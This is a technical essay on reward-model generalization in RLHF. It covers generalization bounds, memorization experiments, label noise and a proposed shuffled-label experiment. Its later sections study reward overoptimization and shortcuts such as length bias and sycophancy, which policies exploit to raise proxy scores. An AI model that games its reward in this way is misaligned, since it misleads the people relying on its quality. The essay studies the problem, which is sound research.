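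Much larger models can have useful bounds if they have enough data. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treat each token, rather than each document, as a data point. They evaluated Llama 2 models on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens after compressing the weights to about 2 bits each. The bound on next-token error was 58.26% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 47.50% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

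At 2 bits per weight, the larger model is about 140 billion bits, or 0.12 bits per training token. That ratio alone gives a gap of about 0.20. If the whole update of a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model were compressed to 2 bits per weight, reaching the same ratio would take about 115 billion comparisons. Quantization therefore can't give a useful bound for a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons unless the update is also made much smaller.

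Two more recent papers also rely on very small updates. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that ordinary adapters are not compressed enough and uses TinyLoRA, which can have as few as one trainable parameter. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses small adapters to obtain guarantees for models that judge the outputs of a separate, fixed language model. The same setup could apply to a reward model if comparison labels replaced the judge's labels.

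### Comparisons that share a prompt

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent data points, and comparisons of responses to the same prompt are not independent. If labelers rank four responses to each prompt, each prompt yields six comparisons, so 30,000 comparisons come from only 5,000 prompts. The inequality is valid if we treat each prompt as one data point and average the errors over its six comparisons, much as Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as one data point. With n = 5,000, every bound on the gap in the earlier table becomes about 2.4 times as large. The bound is 0.12 for 13 numbers and 0.48 for 207.

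The token-level bound allows dependence between data points, but it guarantees less because it covers only new next tokens after passages from the training data, not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is still a real test of generalization because many different tokens could plausibly follow a given passage. A matching result for reward models would cover new labels for the comparisons in the training set. It could bound how much a model had memorized one labeler's choices, but it wouldn't show that the model could score new responses accurately.

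If the same twenty people judged all 30,000 comparisons, the bound applies to new comparisons judged by those twenty, and it doesn't extend to a different group of labelers.

### Guarantees written for reward models

Theorems about reward models often include a dimension d, but it is usually the dimension of the input rather than the update. A reward model can take a vector with 4,096 entries as input and have only 207 trainable parameters, while one with a single input entry can have a million.

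Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound on regret, the true reward lost by choosing whichever response the learned model scores highest. The main term in their bound on the error of the scores shrinks as

N^(−β/(d + 2β)),

where N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of inputs and β describes how smoothly the true reward varies. With β = 1 and d = 10, halving this term takes 4,096 times as much data. With d = 4,096, the size of a typical hidden vector, 30,000 comparisons reduce it by only about a quarter of one percent.

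The theorem is so pessimistic because it has to cover every reward function of a given smoothness, including those that depend on all 4,096 inputs in complicated ways. Pretraining may produce features that make the real function much simpler. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of possible responses, with enough comparisons between them. Without enough comparisons, the estimates may not converge, as in the earlier bandit example where option 3 appeared only once.

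Luo and colleagues get a faster rate when labelers clearly prefer the best response. Their bound on regret is the score error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α), where α runs from 0 for no such assumption toward 1 for very clear preferences. If the score error falls to a hundredth of its original value, the bound falls to about a fifth of its original value when α = 0, but to nearly a hundredth when α is close to 1. Clear preferences can therefore reduce regret without any change in dimension.

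An experiment tested the theory on artificial data with 10 inputs and 16,384 training comparisons, using networks with 64 to about 20 million parameters. Regret fell as the networks grew, stayed nearly flat over a wide range of sizes, and then rose. This looks like the classical pattern of overfitting, but the networks started from random weights, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a larger model also has better pretraining.

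In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) study a network that learns scores from a fixed embedding of each prompt and response. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the learned scores converge to the true ones up to an added constant. In their theorem, d is the number of entries in the embedding, so the guaranteed rate is again extremely slow when there are thousands of them.

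The two dimensions are the same if training changes only a linear head on frozen features, since the head has one weight per feature. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) mentions this design in its analysis of groups of reward models. Its bound depends on the pseudo-dimension (an extension of the VC dimension) of the comparisons the models can make. For a linear head, this is at most about the number of weights. But a capacity that is small for a language model can still be too large for a strong guarantee, as the bound of 0.87 for 4,096 weights shows.

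Other theorems measure capacity in ways that don't directly give the number of directions in an update. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves that the gap for adapters with random factors grows at most as √(r/N), apart from logarithmic terms, where r is the rank and N is the number of training examples. It also constructs data for which the gap is that large. If the rank doubles, keeping the same guarantee therefore takes about twice as much data. But the rank alone doesn't give the size of the gap, because the number of trained weights also depends on the size of the matrices.

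*LEASE* (2024), a paper on reward learning from recorded behavior, bounds the gap between training and test error using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels. If a network can fit random labels perfectly, this measure is at its maximum and the bound is vacuous.

*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a PAC-Bayes bound for a reward model that first infers hidden variables, such as how much safety matters for a given prompt. The paper argues that this model has a tighter guarantee than an ordinary reward model. But the bound's complexity term is a sum over all N training comparisons. If each comparison adds c on average, the total is cN. Dividing by about 2N and taking the square root gives a bound on the gap of at least about √(c/2), however much data there is. Keeping that bound below 0.20 requires c to be less than 0.08, about a ninth of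 a bit. The complexity term also leaves out the trained weights, so the theorem can't show how the dimension of the update affects the gap.

Dimension also can't explain how well a reward model does on data from another source. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained four linear heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested them all on UltraFeedback. The heads had the same number of weights and training pairs, so a bound based on those two numbers would be identical for all four. Their results depended on the size of the differences between their scores and on how well the training comparisons covered the kinds of comparison in the test. Training sets of mostly safety comparisons, for example, contained few of the general instructions that make up much of UltraFeedback.

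## Other explanations of the small gap and how to tell them apart

A reward model could have a small generalization gap after one epoch even if fine-tuning used millions of directions. It trains on each comparison only once, usually at a low learning rate. Its pretrained features may already capture most of what it needs to predict preferences, and the labels are noisy and contain little information. Any of these might keep the gap small.

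The best evidence so far suggests that the gap is small because training is short, not because the models lack capacity. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models with low-rank adapters for several epochs. Accuracy on new comparisons was highest after the first epoch, but the training loss kept falling until the models appeared to have memorized every training comparison. No one seems to have run the experiment that would separate all the explanations, which requires shuffled labels and a range of trainable dimensions.

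### Training on each comparison once

The loss recorded during a single pass is a test loss, because the model scores each batch before training on it. This is true no matter how many parameters the model has.

A lookup table that stores the label of every comparison it has processed and picks at random on the rest would show no gap on a training curve during its first pass. Its running accuracy would be 50%, the same as its accuracy on new comparisons. If we then scored the training comparisons again, its accuracy on them would be 100%.

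With gradient descent, a single pass also limits how much each comparison can change the model, so the gap can stay small even when we score the training comparisons again. Suppose training on a comparison raises its margin by 0.2 more than it raises the margins of new comparisons. If the margin started at zero, the extra 0.2 lowers the log loss from 0.69 to 0.60, a gap of about 0.1. Five passes could increase the extra margin to up to 1 and widen the gap to nearly 0.4.

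Zhu and colleagues prove a related result for their bandit problem. In the earlier example, the first gradient step from equal scores changed each score in proportion to that option's wins minus its losses. In general, after that step,

r(a) − r(b) = α[(wins(a) − losses(a)) − (wins(b) − losses(b))],

where α is the step size, with constant factors absorbed. An option that appears in one comparison can move by only α, while an option that appears in 1,000 can move by up to 1,000α.

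The theorem covers a single step, but a similar limit applies to a whole epoch of small steps. Each time training uses a comparison, it raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, each by α times the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. One label can therefore directly change the difference between the two scores by at most 2α in one pass, or 20α in ten. A real reward model doesn't follow this rule exactly, because its scores depend on shared weights.

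Stopping after one step can also rank options wrongly. Suppose option A wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons and option B wins 90 of 100, against similar opponents. A has 200 more wins than losses and B has 80 more, so one step gives A the higher score, even though A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 90%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores after one step may still be far from the true ones.

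If a single pass over the data keeps the gap small, repeating the data should widen it. Verhoeven and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B reward models on two human preference datasets, PRISM and Community.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Test accuracy after one epoch | Test accuracy after three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 57,900 | 65% | 63% |
| Community | 137,000 | 72% | 69% |

The training loss dropped sharply after each epoch. Verhoeven and colleagues continued five runs for ten epochs and saw the same pattern, which they interpret as memorization of all the training data.

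The size of the drop in training loss after the first epoch estimates the generalization gap in log loss at that point, because the model goes from scoring comparisons it has never seen to scoring ones it has trained on once. If it had learned only general patterns, the loss would hardly change. Anyone who has trained a reward model for two epochs already has this estimate in the training log.

Repeated responses can make this estimate too low. Community has 45,800 conversation turns with four responses each, which is consistent with three comparisons per turn, each pairing the chosen response with one of the others. The model may therefore have already seen a chosen response twice by the end of the epoch, so the loss just before the drop is probably a little lower than a true test loss.

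### Staying close to the pretrained weights

A low learning rate limits how far the weights move in total, so the fine-tuned model stays close to a model that never saw the comparisons. With Adam, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. Over 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.00001, a weight can move about 0.01 if every step goes the same way, but only about 0.0003 if the steps go up or down at random. A pattern that many comparisons share tends to push the weights in a consistent direction, while errors in separate labels mostly push them in unrelated directions.

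If the scores change linearly with the weights, as in the earlier approximation, halving the learning rate has the same effect as halving the number of steps. Four epochs at a quarter of the learning rate should then produce about the same gap as one epoch at the full rate. On this view, repeating the data is harmful only because it increases total training.

The number of epochs can therefore be misleading. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for eight epochs, at a peak learning rate of 0.000001 with 64 comparisons per step. Zhu and colleagues' models began to overfit after one or two epochs, at a learning rate of 0.00001 with 128 comparisons per step. If each weight moves by about the learning rate at every step, eight epochs at the peak rate in *Beyond Binary Preferences* allow only 1.6 times as much movement for each comparison in the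 dataset as one epoch in Zhu and colleagues' training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also lowered its learning rate during training, which brings the two closer. But it kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, so its models may still have overfitted in later epochs.

The learning rate can mislead too. For its second stage of training, *Command A* lowered the peak rate from 0.00004 to 0.000003 but also cut the batch size from 1,024 to 16. With an adaptive optimizer, the second stage could move the weights nearly five times as far per training sample as the first.

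Ouyang and colleagues found that extra epochs hurt their reward model much more than changing the learning rate by up to 50%. This doesn't rule out the learning-rate explanation, because a second epoch doubles the total amount of training, while a 50% higher rate increases it by only half. A fair test would compare runs with the same product of learning rate and number of epochs.

### Pretrained features that separate good responses from bad

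Good features could delay memorization even in a model with enough dimensions to memorize every label. Suppose 20% of the labels in 10,000 comparisons are wrong. The model has one shared feature that identifies the better response in every comparison, plus 10,000 private features, each present in only one comparison.

At the start of training, 8,000 labels push the weight on the shared feature up and 2,000 push it down, for a net of 6,000 pushes up. Each private weight gets one push, so the shared weight grows 6,000 times as fast. It levels off when the model gives the better response an 80% chance, which matches the share of correct labels. The private weights take much longer to grow large enough to fit the 2,000 wrong labels. If training stops before then, there is no gap in accuracy, because the model scores 80% on both the training labels and new labels of the same quality.

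Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, observed this sequence in BERT. They trained it to label the names of people, places and organizations in text, after randomly permuting up to half of the training labels. Performance rose quickly, then stayed level for several epochs without BERT fitting the corrupted labels. BERT then began to memorize them, and validation performance fell. With 30% noise, validation performance dropped by only 0.9% if training stopped during the level period.

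BERT eventually memorized the noise, so a lack of capacity can't explain why it ignored the noise at first. Pretraining seems to be the reason, since a randomly initialized copy had no such period of level performance. But BERT can also fail to learn useful patterns when they are rare. It needed at least 25 examples of one type of name to begin learning it, and about 100 before its performance leveled off.

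Zhu and colleagues' smallest reward model is about the same size as BERT-Base, and they trained it with a tenth of the learning rate that Tänzer and colleagues used. Yet its log loss started to rise after one or two epochs. One likely reason is that pretrained features identify names much more reliably than they identify the better of two responses. The two studies also used different measures, and log loss can rise before a model makes more mistakes.

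Memorization can also be delayed without pretraining. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained multilayer perceptrons (simple neural networks) on data with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted. After five epochs, the networks still predicted the original label for 83% to 96% of the corrupted examples and had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorization began around epoch 10, and by epoch 200 the networks had memorized at least 96% of the wrong labels. The delay only requires common patterns to be easier to learn than individual labels.

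Better models may take longer to memorize labels. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022), a model with high test accuracy took many more training steps to fit a set of random labels than a model with low test accuracy did.

Evidence from reward models is mixed. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that reward models with 7 billion parameters gained less accuracy from each doubling of the data than models with 350 million or 1 billion. If extra parameters mainly caused overfitting, the largest models should have benefited most from more data. Better pretrained features would explain why the largest models needed the extra data less.

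But the features don't account for all of the improvement over chance. In the earlier experiments with frozen networks, training only the head achieved between 62% and 76% of it. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that their models did better on training comparisons where people had a strong preference, but that preference strength made little difference on new comparisons, except in extreme cases. If the features clearly separated good responses from bad, strong preferences should have been easier to predict on new comparisons too. On PRISM, however, the training loss included a term for preference strength, which may explain some of the difference.

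### Noisy labels with little information

Disagreement between labelers limits accuracy on new comparisons but doesn't by itself make the gap small, because the model could still memorize the training labels. Memorizing them takes only one bit of storage per label, as in the sine classifier example.

Label noise can slow memorization, though. If two similar comparisons have opposite labels, their gradients on the shared features largely cancel. To fit both labels, the model has to learn features that distinguish the two comparisons, and only those two labels provide a gradient for doing so.

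Shen and colleagues tested label noise by flipping 30% of the labels in four preference datasets. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. Their predicted probabilities on RewardBench moved closer to 50% as the share of flipped labels rose.

We would expect this if the models learned how often people prefer each kind of response instead of memorizing individual labels. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers the share favoring A to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. A model that learns this frequency still ranks A first, but with less confidence.

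Flipping labels also weakens the evidence in the dataset. With 30% of the labels flipped, the average label favors the better response only 0.4 times as much as before, so detecting the difference equally well takes roughly 1/0.4², or about 6, times as many comparisons. The flips should therefore have about the same effect as cutting the dataset to a sixth, which is 2.6 halvings. In earlier experiments, each halving lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points, so the flips would lower it by about 3 to 8 points. Starting from 70%, that would leave 89% to 96% of the original accuracy, close to the result in most of Shen and colleagues' experiments.

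In most cases, the flipped labels may have done little harm beyond diluting the evidence. The main exception is Llama-2-7B, which kept only 79% of its accuracy on HH and 85% on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. If its best accuracy on HH was 70%, its accuracy fell to about 55%, which is a loss of about three quarters of its improvement over chance. Memorization or unstable training could explain such a large loss, and we would need the training accuracy to tell which.

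Reward models may memorize real disagreements sooner than random flips. *NoiseBench* (2024), a benchmark of noisy labels for recognizing names in text, found that models memorized real labeling errors immediately and simulated errors only later. Real errors often follow patterns. If some labelers always prefer the longer response, for example, a reward model can learn this preference as easily as any other pattern. Learning it would also help the model predict new labels from the same people, so it would not widen the gap.

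### How many labels a given number of dimensions can memorize

For a linear reward head on frozen features, Cover's theorem from 1965 gives an exact answer. Suppose the head has H weights, and we label n comparisons by tossing a coin. If there are no coincidences among the features, the probability that some choice of weights fits every label is

P = 2^(1−n) × Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k from 0 to H − 1,

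where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. This is the same as the probability of getting fewer than H heads in n − 1 coin tosses, so it is exactly one half when n = 2H.

For a large head, the probability of fitting every label falls abruptly as the number of comparisons grows. With 4,096 weights, it is 98% for 8,000 comparisons, 50% for 8,192 and about 1% for 8,400.

Above this limit, the head can still fit many of the labels. Suppose we code the labels as +1 and −1 and fit them by least squares. In the prediction for each comparison, that comparison's own label has an average weight of H/n, and the other labels add noise. If no comparison has unusual influence, the training accuracy on random labels is about Φ(√(H/(n − H))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy on new random labels is 50%, so any training accuracy above that is memorization.

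| Trained weights | Random labels they can fit perfectly half the time | Training accuracy on 30,000 random labels, by least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 207 | 414 | 53% |
| 774 | 1,548 | 56% |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 65% |
| 15,000 | 30,000 | 84% |

In the last row, weights that fit all 30,000 labels exist half the time, but least squares doesn't find them because it minimizes squared error, not the number of mistakes. If the linear approximation holds, roughly the same figures apply to random subspace training, with d in place of H. A reward model restricted to 774 directions could therefore memorize very little, but one with 15,000 could memorize most of the labels.

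Experiments on whole networks measure capacity in bits instead. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small GPT-style models from scratch on random token sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. The information stored leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter as they increased the training data. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, after the models had seen each fact 1,000 times.

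Storing 30,000 one-bit labels at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter would take roughly 8,300 to 15,000 parameters. At the higher rate, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters could store about 24 billion bits, or about 370,000 bits for each of its 64,832 comparison labels. But Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with batches of 2,048 sequences, so a reward model trained for one epoch may store far less.

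They also found that models trained on large text datasets began to generalize only once the data exceeded their capacity. If the same rule held for fine-tuning, a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model would memorize its comparisons and do badly on new ones, which it doesn't. The rule probably doesn't carry over because a reward model starts from pretrained weights and trains only briefly.

Fine-tuned language models can memorize arbitrary labels if they train for long enough. *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 on questions with their real answers, and again with each answer replaced by 32 random characters. The training loss was close to zero in both cases after 100 epochs. A random 32-character string contains well over 100 bits, so memorizing one is much harder than memorizing a preference label.

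### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could decide between these explanations by extending the random subspace test for reward models described earlier, which already includes shuffled labels. They would add full fine-tuning, train for many epochs instead of one, and repeat the measurements on training and new comparisons at regular intervals. For each explanation, the table shows the predicted result for full fine-tuning and the change that should most affect the gap after one epoch.

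| Explanation | True labels, many epochs | Shuffled labels, many epochs | What should change the one-epoch gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning can use only a few directions | Gap stays small | Training accuracy stays near 50% | Restricting d even further |
| Single pass | Gap grows with each epoch | Training accuracy approaches 100% | Repeating comparisons within the epoch |
| Low learning rate | Gap grows, more slowly at lower rates | Training accuracy approaches 100%, later at lower rates | Raising the learning rate |
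| Good pretrained features | Gap stays small for a while, then grows | Model fits these labels much more slowly than true ones | Starting from a less pretrained model |
| Noisy labels | Gap grows as the model fits the wrong labels | Model fits these labels slowly | Changing the share of wrong labels |

Researchers have completed only parts of this experiment. Verhoeven and colleagues trained on true labels for several epochs, and their results contradict the prediction that the gap stays small. They used adapters instead of full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning should memorize at least as much. They cite two studies from 2025. Hou and colleagues found that smaller updates memorize less, and Wang and Li found that models trained with adapters memorize substantially less than fully fine-tuned ones. The number of trainable parameters therefore probably matters over many epochs, even if it isn't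 the reason for the small gap after one.

No one appears to have trained reward models on shuffled labels while varying d. *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers* (2021) used a similar design for another task. It gave random binary labels to pairs of sentences and measured memorization by training accuracy.

The labels have to be random, not just wrong. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that if a shuffled label can never match the original, the input still contains information about the new label. The problem is worst with only two possible labels, because every new label is then the reverse of the original. A reward model trained on reversed labels could learn to prefer worse responses, and it would predict new reversed labels just as well as an ordinary reward model predicts true ones. Choosing the label for each comparison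 by coin toss avoids this.

Each prompt should also supply only one comparison, so that no response appears twice in an epoch. To separate the effect of repetition from that of the learning rate, some runs should use more epochs at a proportionally lower rate.

Verhoeven and colleagues' method of measuring memorization would make the results more precise. They trained 25 models on different subsets of the data, so that each comparison was used to train 20 models and left out for the other five. Subtracting the average probability that the five gave to the preferred response from the average that the 20 gave shows how much training on that comparison helped. Both averages are for the same comparison, so the result doesn't depend on whether the test set is harder than the training set.

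The most informative test would track training accuracy over time for different values of d. For example, a reward model could be trained on 30,000 comparisons with shuffled labels, once in a subspace of 1,000 dimensions and once in a subspace of 1 million. If stopping after a single pass prevents memorization, training accuracy should be close to 50% in both subspaces after one epoch. After many epochs, the least-squares formula predicts that accuracy would level off at around 57% in the smaller subspace, while it could reach 100% in the larger one. These results would show that short training explains the small gap after one epoch, and that a low dimension would be needed to keep the gap small over longer training.

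### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible, and good pretrained features may be why the intrinsic dimension is low. If pretraining has produced a few strong features that predict people's preferences, a random subspace of modest dimension is likely to contain a good solution. Full fine-tuning also learns to use those features first, and a single epoch at a low learning rate ends before the model has fitted many of the errors in individual labels.

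In that case, full fine-tuning would use few directions early in training and more later. Its effective dimension after one epoch would be low, even though the model could memorize every label with further training. The low dimension would result from good features and short training, not from a separate limit on what the model can learn.

Researchers could test whether dimension has its own effect by keeping the pretrained model fixed and changing only d. They could also keep d fixed and train from checkpoints saved early and late in pretraining, like those Aghajanyan and colleagues used. If the later checkpoints had smaller gaps after the same amount of training, then better features would reduce overfitting through something other than the number of trainable directions.

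## What a small gap does not protect against

The generalization gap is measured on comparisons from the same source as the training data, but a policy trained to get high scores gradually stops writing the kind of responses that labelers compared. The reward model can be badly wrong about the policy's new responses even if its generalization gap is zero.

Suppose one response in a thousand has a feature that a reward model rates far too highly, such as a list of invented references. Only about 0.2% of comparisons include such a response, so the mistake lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on both training and new comparisons. A test set of 10,000 comparisons can't reveal it, because chance moves the measured accuracy by about half a point. But if a developer generates 1,000 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one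 has the feature, and the developer will then keep a response that has it. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse by making the feature more common with each update.

### Overoptimization against a gold reward model

Overoptimization means pushing a policy to score ever higher on a reward model until the true quality of its responses falls. Measuring it takes many judgments of true quality, which are expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

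Next, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the policy had moved by the KL divergence between its responses and those of the original policy. For best-of-n sampling, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

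The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is 1.25 and comes at about n = 1,400. Halving β doubles the peak and lets the policy move twice as far before its responses get worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, β log d takes the place of βd.

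Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. All trained on the same 90,000 comparisons, so they had between about 33 and 33,000 parameters per comparison. The largest proxy was the hardest to exploit, although the old rule of thumb implies it should have been the easiest. As with accuracy, better pretraining may explain much of this advantage.

More data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a log loss close to that of guessing. Training for four epochs instead of one didn't change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The extra epochs may have been harmless because the gold model's labels contained no random errors to memorize.

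Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same test log loss lead to similar gold scores after best-of-1,000 sampling, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. A low test loss may therefore be a sign that a reward model is hard to exploit. But a proxy trained on 1,000 comparisons could have a small gap because it is close to chance on both those comparisons and new ones, so a small gap is not a sign that it is hard to exploit.

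Ordinary noise in the proxy can't easily explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy score brings an expected gold gain of

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real, so the policy improves less than its proxy score does but never gets worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data but not at lengths absent from that data. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

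The main weakness of this design is that a gold model judges quality in place of a person. If the gold model overrates long answers, the experiment counts length as true quality and can't detect that a proxy has copied the mistake.

### Later experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) repeated the experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to make it more realistic. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. Optimizing against a single proxy again led to overoptimization.

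They also trained groups of five proxies on the same comparisons, varying only the initial weights of the reward head and the order of the data. Scoring each response by the lowest of its five scores prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, and so did subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. Averaging the scores wasn't enough when the labels were noisy. Reinforcement learning also required a small penalty on the KL divergence. With a single proxy, preventing overoptimization required a KL penalty 20 times as large, and this larger penalty noticeably reduced the final gold score.

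As with the earlier ensembles of adapters, different training runs seem to have made different mistakes on unfamiliar responses. Taking the lowest of the five proxies' scores removes a mistake if at least one proxy doesn't make it, but not if all five learned it from the same data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fully fine-tuned proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion for one epoch, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. This peak closely followed

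a + b√(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A formula with log M in place of its square root did almost as well, at 99.0%.

The benefit of more data grows slowly under either formula. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 0.42, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by 0.34. Part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset had two prompts and the largest had 1,000.

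Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a policy can gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of the gold scores, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, then 30,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 6.4, or roughly best-of-1,600 sampling. Beyond that, the limit stops rising. The limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the reward model, and it holds for any way of using the comparisons.

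The simplified model assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about responses that were not part of it. The experiments tested new responses to new prompts. If the assumption were literally true, there would be no gain on these. The theory therefore matches the shape of the curve but does not explain how reward models generalize.

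### Shortcuts along a single direction

A low-dimensional update can still produce a reward model that is easy to exploit. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the comparisons in a dataset. A reward model with one trained number, a weight on length, can reach 60% accuracy on both training and new comparisons. About 100 comparisons are enough to learn the pattern, since 60 wins out of 100 is two standard errors above chance.

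The earlier bound based on description length guarantees that this reward model, with one 16-bit parameter and 30,000 comparisons, has an accuracy gap of at most 1.5 percentage points. Although the model has the lowest possible dimension and a small gap, a policy trained against it would write longer and longer responses. The guarantee doesn't apply to those responses because they don't come from the same source as the comparisons.

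The longer response is the preferred one in thousands of labeled comparisons, so the reward model learns early in training to prefer longer responses. Stopping after one epoch or lowering the learning rate is unlikely to remove this preference.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) calls features like this shortcuts. Other examples are an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A shortcut predicts the labels in the training data without being what people want, so it can fail on data from another source. If the shorter response won 60% of the comparisons in another dataset, the length-only model's accuracy there would be 40%.

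Verhoeven and colleagues measured examples of this in their experiments. Their adapters had 22.5 million trainable parameters, about 2% of the total. To find out what the reward models had learned, they trained a small network to predict from features of the user and the two responses how well the reward models did on each comparison. They then estimated how much each feature contributed.

In the PRISM dataset, where responses came from 21 language models, the most influential feature was which model had written each response. The reward models favored much the same language models as people did, so this shortcut would help on new comparisons from PRISM. It helps little in reinforcement learning, where a single policy writes all the responses.

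All the responses in the Community dataset came from one language model, so that shortcut wasn't available. Instead, the reward models memorized the choices of users with at most a secondary education, and did much worse on new comparisons from this group. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that could explain this. The clearest difference was that almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The reward models never received this information directly, so they must have picked up on something in the prompts and choices.

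Length and complexity influenced the reward models more than twice as much on new PRISM comparisons as on training comparisons (0.36 against 0.15), and twice as much on Community (0.20 against 0.10). Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorize the training comparisons in which people preferred the shorter or simpler response, but otherwise favor the longer one. A policy's responses are new, so the memorized exceptions do little to stop it from exploiting this preference for length. These estimates show only which features predict a reward model's behavior, not how it computes a score. A smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

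Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or response models for testing. Developers could also check for a known shortcut, such as favoring longer responses, by splitting their existing test set according to whether the longer response was preferred. If it was preferred in 60% of the comparisons, a reward model with 70% accuracy overall might be right on 85% of those and only 47.5% of the rest.

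*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can handle diverse preferences. It has 1,097 instances, each with four responses in controlled styles, for a total of 4,388 responses and 13,164 prompts. If each style is the right choice for a quarter of the prompts, as these numbers suggest, a reward model that always ranks the four styles in the same order would get 50% of pairs right and choose the best response 25% of the time. The best of the 24 reward models tested got 70.0% of pairs right and chose the best response 49.3% of the time.

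### Restricting and regularizing the update

If training fewer directions prevented shortcuts, a frozen network with a trained head should do well on unfamiliar data. The table shows results from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* for 2-billion-parameter models trained on 400,000 comparisons. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are the two outside tests used in the ensemble experiment.

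| Training method | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only, network frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Network and head | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Network and head, softened labels | 71.5% | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Network and head, text-generation loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The frozen network was the least accurate on all three tests. But when trained on only 8,000 comparisons, it had done better than the fully trained network on one outside test, so a severe restriction may help when data are scarce. Softening the labels, a common defense against overconfidence, didn't help on any of the tests.

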